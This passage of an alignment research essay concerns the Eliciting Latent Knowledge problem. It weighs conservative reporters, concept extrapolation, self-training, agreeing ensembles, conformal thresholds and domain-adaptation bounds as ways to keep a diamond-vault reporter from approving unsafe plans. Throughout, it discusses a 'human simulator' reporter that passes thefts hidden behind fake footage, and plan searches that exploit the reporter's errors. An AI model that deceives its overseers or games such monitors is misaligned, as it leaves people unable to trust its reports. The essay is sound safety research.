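But the search procedure has no test for whether a plan is in C. It may propose a plan with an ambiguous result, and the reporter will answer a question that its guarantee doesn't cover. The owner can exclude plans that grind the diamond to dust because she has thought of them, but she can't do the same for plans that use a kind of radiation she doesn't know about. She therefore needs some way to detect when a plan falls outside C.

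Another critic proposed that the reporter answer the easy cases and some difficult but clear ones, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner could then look only for plans that get a clear YES. For example, if we want to be sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, we can choose a future where that is clear, without needing a definition of "person" that covers every possible arrangement of molecules.

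This is a strong reply because the reporter can call any number of clear cases ambiguous and still be safe, so it doesn't have to find the exact boundary between the two. The proponents argue that knowing when to stop requires knowledge of our values. That may be true of stopping at the last possible moment, but stopping much earlier may require far less. For example, a dog's owner can reject every plan that rearranges the dog's molecules without knowing what people want dogs for.

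The reporter must still never call an ambiguous case clear. If it has no reason to suspect that a mirrored dog is unusual, it will answer YES with complete confidence. Like the original definition of a conservative reporter, the proposal makes it harmless to call a clear case ambiguous, but avoiding the opposite mistake is as hard as before.

### Declining when familiar features come apart

The labels themselves may be enough to warn the learner. For example, if licences and experience always went together in the easy set, a conservative learner would decline to approve the foreign pilot, even without knowing why the organisers cared about licences.

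This works if the learner already describes pilots by a short list of sensible features, but real cases have countless features that never varied in training. All the training dogs had the same molecular handedness, and none had stood in exactly the spot where the next dog is standing. A learner that declines whenever anything is new will never be helpful, but one that ignores features that never varied will approve the mirrored dog.

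The proponents conclude that the learner needs to detect cases that are unfamiliar "with respect to our values". They also note that people could reject all very sophisticated plans, but would then be unable to compete with those who were less careful.

At least one alternative, comparing consequences instead of features, uses fewer values. Dogs that the owner had called healthy usually had good organs and went on eating, but the predictor would forecast that the mirrored dog starves despite its good organs. The reporter could decline to answer because the forecast separates two things that had gone together. This requires a predictor that models the chemistry and a forecast that runs long enough to show the starvation, rather than ending when the dog leaves the operating table.

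The critic who suggested this reply also mentioned programs that generate pictures of faces. They produce faces that weren't in their training data and rarely produce anything that isn't a face, which suggests that some concepts are natural enough to learn from examples. Another commenter answered that a program may be good at producing faces but bad at judging whether a given picture shows one. If we score a picture by the probability the program assigns to it, most of the score may depend on fine random detail, so a smooth picture of something else can score very well. The vault's reporter has to judge plans produced by a search procedure, which is the harder task.

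### Answers that need no values

One critic accepted that the mirrored dog was ambiguous but still expected a solution to ELK to answer many new cases correctly, using only logic and some fairly weak assumptions.

We can infer very little about unlabelled cases from the labels by logic alone. Of all the ways to answer YES or NO that agree with the labels, exactly half answer YES to any particular unlabelled case, by the same counting that Ebtekar and colleagues use for the numbers from 0 to 18. Any conclusion about such a case therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions, however weak they seem.

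An assumption that extends a concept to new cases needn't involve values. "Moving a diamond one centimetre to the left, well inside the vault, does not take it out of the vault" is a plain fact, and it gives correct answers for positions that nobody has labelled. The claim that any extension of a concept requires values is therefore too strong. Its proponents have a better case that extending a concept to every situation requires values, but the reporter in the vault doesn't have to do that.

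The owner's values can also enter earlier, in the choice of question. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) responds to the objection that no classification is objective if our interests decide how we classify things. It argues that people in a field decide which similarities and causes matter, and the world then determines whether a classification supports reliable predictions about them. It adds that people must state their purpose before they see the results, or they could adjust it to fit any result.

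If the vault's owner says in advance that she wants a stone that a jeweller will buy at full price, the question about diamond dust has an answer, which is NO. The organisers of the paragliding event could also have said whether they wanted to obey the law or to prevent accidents. Neither statement teaches a machine human values in general. But people would have to foresee which of their purposes a strange plan might affect, and the dog's owner could not have done that.

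### Keeping several extensions open

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem for many years, doesn't expect a learner to choose the right extension at once. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he says "model splintering" occurs when the features behind a goal or concept stop fitting together, and he calls extending the concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation". He describes a single scale that runs from a car in a new colour to a revolution in physics.

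In one of his examples, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and pictures of other people have the word "sad". A system that learns from these pictures could rely on the faces or on the words. If it later receives a picture of a smiling person with "sad" written on it, it should detect that the face and the word no longer match and produce several candidate rules, including one based on faces and one based on words. His group published a set of tests for this ability.

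Even simple pictures contain many candidate features. If each training picture shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other, people see an upper digit and a lower digit. But a system could also rely on the left curve of the upper zero, or on hundreds of other details. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled pictures can narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between upper and lower digits, but if they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, other features matter. More knowledge of the world can therefore show which features to consider, even without new labels.

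Armstrong has also tried to describe splintering mathematically. In his scheme, each model of the world has a set of features and assigns probabilities to their values. For example, the ideal gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature, while a newer model describes atoms bouncing around. We can translate the newer model's predictions into the older model's terms and compare them. The new model only adds detail if the predictions match exactly; otherwise, it also reveals errors in the old one. Armstrong says the scheme is so general that it is easy to construct examples where extrapolation succeeds and examples where it fails, so he expects to learn more from experiments.

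Armstrong is more optimistic about a problem that closely resembles the choice between the human simulator and the direct translator. Suppose a system learns from videos of happy people. The rule "make videos like these" fits the data perfectly. Armstrong believes that if the system has a good model of the world, "make actual people happy" would be among the next best candidates, because it fits far better than a rule about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Designers might then only need to rule out the first candidate. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

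With such a list, a conservative reporter could answer YES only when every candidate meaning gives YES. For the mirrored dog, "its organs are in good condition" gives YES and "it can live on ordinary food" gives NO, so the reporter rejects the plan. As with the designer's list of concepts, this rule protects the owner from Goodman's problem only if the intended meaning is among the candidates.

Waismann's problem is different because there is no intended meaning for the list to contain. Armstrong gives temperature as an example of a concept with more than one successor. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, but the feeling that today is hot is an equally direct successor to the old idea. He also doubts that human values have a single true essence for a system to discover. Where a concept's successors conflict, the reporter can answer NO and report the conflict to the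 owner, who then has to decide, as the organisers did when the foreign pilot arrived.

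## Whether a guarantee with a small error rate would be enough

Most of the arguments so far hold the reporter to a standard that nobody expects of a real system. One critic of the iteration objected that a reporter can never be 100% sure of a YES, because that would take infinite evidence, and considered a threshold of 99% instead. The proponents had already said they suspected a much weaker guarantee would lead to the same iteration.

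A 99% guarantee could mean that the reporter answers YES in at most 1% of the cases whose true answer is NO (the false YES rate), or that at most 1% of its YES answers are wrong.

A reporter can keep its false YES rate low without knowing anything. If it ignores the question and answers YES to a random 1% of plans, its false YES rate is 1%, and it is almost certain to be helpful if there are many plans outside the easy set. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) mentions the same trivial solution in medicine, where a rule that treats a random 1% of patients harms at most 1% of them. The vault's owner cares more about the share of YES answers that are wrong, but that depends on how many of the proposed plans are safe.

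### Feeding uncertain answers back

Suppose the first reporter is 99% sure that a new plan is safe. The critic saw two ways to label the plan for the next round of training. We can label it YES, as if we were certain, or "99% likely to be YES".

Errors accumulate if we label new settings YES one at a time. One critic imagined 20 actuators, each on or off, which gives 2^20 settings, half of them safe. If each round adds one setting, the iteration must add 524,269 labels (2^19 − 19). If each label has a 2^−10 chance of being wrong (about 0.1%), we should expect about 512 wrong labels, and the chance of having none is about 10^−223.

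This calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, but the next reporter may learn from wrong labels to make more mistakes. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study classifiers that learn from their own labels on gradually changing examples. They prove that in the worst case the loss doubles with every two changes, so a classifier that starts with a loss of 0.1% can reach 50% after 20 changes. If the examples don't change, the loss grows at most linearly, to no more than 2.1% after 20 rounds.

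If we keep the label "99% likely", the errors don't compound in this way, but the reporter can't become more certain than the original data allow. Kumar and colleagues describe a simple version of this problem. A classifier trained on its own probabilities may never change, because it already fits them as well as any classifier could.

One commenter thought that a reporter that tracked its uncertainty would become less confident as it moved further from the easy set, and that this involved no paradox. Suppose a first-round label is 99% certain, and a second-round YES is 99% certain if that label is right and worthless otherwise. The second-round YES is then only about 98% certain overall, so a reporter with a 99% threshold stops after one round. The learner with the list of rectangles also generalises only a little before it stops.

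Self-training often works much better than the worst case. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to classify the gender of students in American yearbook photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining the network on its own labels for the latest photographs raised the 75% to 77%. Retraining it gradually instead, on its own labels for each intermediate period in order, raised the 75% to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the gradual method raised accuracy from 32% to 88%.

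So unlabelled cases can supply useful information, as the proponents hoped new sensor recordings would, but the intermediate steps have to be small. When the researchers replaced the intermediate angles with a changing mixture of nearly upright and fully rotated digits, the error rate was 66%. Even the successful runs ended with error rates of 12% and 16%, up from 2% or 3%.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier that starts with no errors can stay error-free if it has unlimited unlabelled examples and the gap between the two classes is wider than the distance any example moves in one step. If we compare plans by their footage, a perfect fake leaves no such gap, because its footage is identical to that of a plan that works.

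### Reporters that must agree

The proponents suggested training several reporters, each with a 99% guarantee, and accepting a plan only if they all answer YES. They thought this could raise the guarantee to 99.9%. If the reporters err independently, two that each pass 1% of unsafe plans would both pass only one unsafe plan in 10,000, and three would all pass only one in a million.

A critic replied with a counterexample in which the errors are not independent. Each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the true answer is YES (safe) up to 0.5 and NO above it. Every reporter answers YES to its own random half of the safe cases and to every case between 0.50 and 0.51. All reporters are therefore wrongly positive on the same 1% of cases, so any group of them is too.

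Requiring the reporters to agree makes the owner's position worse here, because each extra reporter halves the number of safe cases the group accepts without removing any of the unsafe ones.

| Reporters that must agree | Correct YES answers, as a share of all cases | False YES answers, as a share of all cases | Share of YES answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 96% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1% | 93% |
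| 5 | 1.6% | 1% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 1% | 5% |

The proponents had suggested giving each reporter different sensor data, such as camera images, laser measurements and sound. This should help against a fake that only looks like a diamond. The critic answered that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, since the same laws of physics produce them all. The reporters would also learn from the same human labels, so all of them could be human simulators.

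Experiments with language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

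Averaging several models' answers doesn't remove mistakes that all the models make. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates from up to 15 models on four sets of questions. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging would have made the bias about three to four times smaller, but on three of the four sets it hardly reduced the bias.

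Requiring unanimity, as suggested for ensembles of probes, should prevent more errors than averaging or voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on only 1.6%, but that is still far more than independent errors would produce. If 15 models each erred independently on 30% of questions, they would all be wrong on about one question in 70 million.

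Requiring reporters to agree therefore can't remove the errors they all share. If a tenth of each reporter's 1% false YES rate comes from mistakes they all make, adding reporters can't bring the combined rate below 0.1%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar lower limit from a statistical model of correlated errors.

### A threshold set by known thefts

Conformal prediction, the method behind Luo and colleagues' warning systems, can limit the false YES rate even if the reporter is inaccurate. The owner collects n plans that she knows end in theft and gives each a score, such as the reporter's confidence that the diamond is safe. She accepts a new plan only if it scores higher than all of them.

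Suppose the new plan also ends in theft and is exchangeable with the n known thefts. Its score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance that it comes first is 1/(n + 1), or less if there are ties. With 999 known thefts, this chance is 0.1%.

A poor score doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it makes the owner reject more safe plans, as does having too few examples of dangerous ones. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule using only the ranking and n known dangerous cases can keep its rate of missed dangers below ε only by rejecting at least 1 − (n+1)ε of the safe cases. With 99 known thefts and a limit of 0.1%, she would have to reject at least 90% of safe plans.

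The guarantee is an average over both the known thefts she might have collected and the new ones, but in practice she has one collection and uses it repeatedly. If the thefts are independent draws from one source, there is about a 5% chance that her 999 examples give her a threshold that passes more than 0.3% of new thefts. The average can also hide a method of theft that always succeeds, if it is rare enough. Luo and colleagues note that failures can be correlated, so the guarantee is more reassuring to a single driver than to a company with a large fleet.

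The larger problem for the vault is exchangeability, which already fails for thefts outside the easy set. Searching for plans also breaks exchangeability, even if every theft the search considers comes from the same source as the known ones. Suppose the search considers 1,000 new thefts and proposes the one with the highest score. The chance that this plan scores higher than all 999 known thefts is 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. With a million new thefts, it is 99.9%.

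Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) deal with this kind of selection in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design a better protein. They restore the guarantee by weighting each case by the probability that the design process would propose it, divided by its probability in the original data.

For the vault, the method would refuse to answer more often. Suppose the search is 1,000 times as likely to propose a certain plan as the original source was, so the plan has a weight of 1,000, while each of the 999 known cases has a weight of 1. The plan then has about half of the total weight, and the method can't give a definite answer at the 0.1% level. The owner would need about 999,000 known cases to get one. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) explains that conformal methods give larger sets of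 possible answers as the designed cases move further from the training data. The vault has only two possible answers, YES and NO, so the method refuses when the set contains both.

The weights also can't be calculated for a plan that the original source would never produce, because that would require dividing by zero. If all the known cases come from the easy set, this applies to every plan outside it. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction extends in theory to any data distribution, but they call the most general version exceedingly impractical to compute.

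### Carrying an error rate over to new cases

Another theorem allows the training cases and the new cases to come from different distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every rule on the designer's list satisfies the following bound, apart from a correction for using finite samples:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + distance + λ

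To find the distance, we compare how often each pair of rules on the list disagrees on the training cases with how often it disagrees on the new ones. The distance is the largest difference for any pair. We can estimate it without labels, because checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the two kinds of cases that any single rule on the list achieves.

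The bound follows from three inequalities. A rule's error on new cases is at most the compromise rule's error on those cases plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on them. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on the training cases plus the distance. On the training cases, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors.

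In the grid of 100 plans, the training cases are the ten on the diagonal and the new cases are the other 90. Suppose one rectangle has the first dial from 0 to 6 and the second from 3 to 9, and another has these ranges swapped. The two rectangles agree on the whole diagonal but disagree on 66 of the new cases, so the distance is at least 73%. Even if the true concept is a rectangle, which makes λ zero, the theorem can't rule out that a reporter with a perfect record on the diagonal is wrong about 73% of the new cases.

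A shorter list of rules can reduce the distance, but it may increase λ. Suppose the predictor is accurate and 10% of the new plans leave a perfect fake. If the list includes both the direct translator and the human simulator, λ is zero, but the two disagree on those plans, so the distance is at least 10%. If the list contains only the human simulator, the distance is zero because there is no other rule to disagree with it, but λ is 10%.

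The owner would see nothing wrong with the shorter list, because its one rule fits every training label and the measured distance is zero. Only labels for the new plans would reveal the 10%. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) acknowledges the same gap in a related bound, where the corresponding term can't be controlled or estimated without labels from the new cases.

### Searching through millions of plans

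Suppose the owner obtained a very low false YES rate that held outside the easy set. Her search covers 10 million plans, of which only ten are safe. The reporter accepts all ten, and it wrongly accepts one in a million of the others, which is another ten. Half of the accepted plans are therefore unsafe, although the reporter is right about 99.9999% of the plans.

With a false YES rate of 1%, the reporter would wrongly accept about 100,000 plans, and only one accepted plan in 10,000 would be safe. For 99% of the accepted plans to be safe, the rate would have to be about one in 100 million. She would need about 100 million known thefts to get that rate from the conformal threshold.

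Searching fewer plans would not change the proportion of accepted plans that are unsafe, because it would remove safe and unsafe ones alike. Using a source that proposes a larger share of safe plans would reduce it. If one proposed plan in ten were safe, a reporter with a false YES rate of one in a million would be wrong in only about nine of every million acceptances. The owner might get such a source by having people propose the plans, but then she would be less likely to find plans that no human would think of.

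These figures assume that the search doesn't favour cases where the reporter is wrong, but a search guided by the reporter's score may do so. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns of a similar effect, in which more optimisation causes a larger shift away from the original data.

A small test is unlikely to reveal errors this rare. A reporter that passes one unsafe plan in a million would have a 99.9% chance of passing none in a test of 1,000 thefts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula for how such risks grow with use. If a random query stays below some level of risk with probability p, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − pⁿ. If p is 99.9999% and there are 10 million queries, that chance is above 99.99%.

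Developers can sometimes forecast these failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then extrapolates from the largest values. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The vault's owner could use this method to forecast thefts if the plans come from a fixed source and she can recognise the thefts. She couldn't use it to predict how the reporter performs once a search starts looking for the reporter's errors.

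### One decision and many

For a single decision, the owner should compare the chance that this particular accepted plan is unsafe with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will steal the diamond tonight, and a plan would prevent this if the reporter's YES is right. If the YES has a 1% chance of being wrong and a wrong YES means losing the diamond, running the plan cuts the risk of losing it from 5% to 1%. If the risk without the plan were only 0.1%, running it would increase the risk tenfold.

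More generally, if a wrong YES loses L and a right one gains G, running the plan is worthwhile on average when the chance of error is below G/(G+L). If the loss is 999 times the gain, that limit is 0.1%, so the 99% guarantee is far too weak, though it is enough for some decisions where the loss is smaller relative to the gain.

Repeated decisions require a much lower error rate if a single loss is irreversible. An owner who runs a new plan every night for ten years makes about 3,650 decisions. If each carries an independent 1% risk of losing the diamond, her chance of keeping it is about one in 10^16. Holding the risk of each decision below one in 365,000 would keep the total risk below 1%, even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one loss can't exceed the sum of the separate risks.

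When people can recover from mistakes, the expected number of mistakes may matter more. Jin and Egami's guarantee limits the chance that a treatment rule harms a new patient to a chosen level α, if new patients come from the same population as those in the original study. The expected number harmed among m patients is then at most mα, so with a 1% limit, up to 100 in 10,000 patients would be harmed on average. A hospital might accept this for a mild side effect but not for a fatal one.

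Correlated errors can be better for one owner and worse for a group. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reporter is a human simulator that will approve a theft every night, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. An owner with one diamond has a 99% chance of keeping it for ten years, much better than with an independent 1% risk every night. A company that uses the same reporter in 1,000 vaults would lose ten diamonds on average on the first night in either case, but with the shared error it has a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once.
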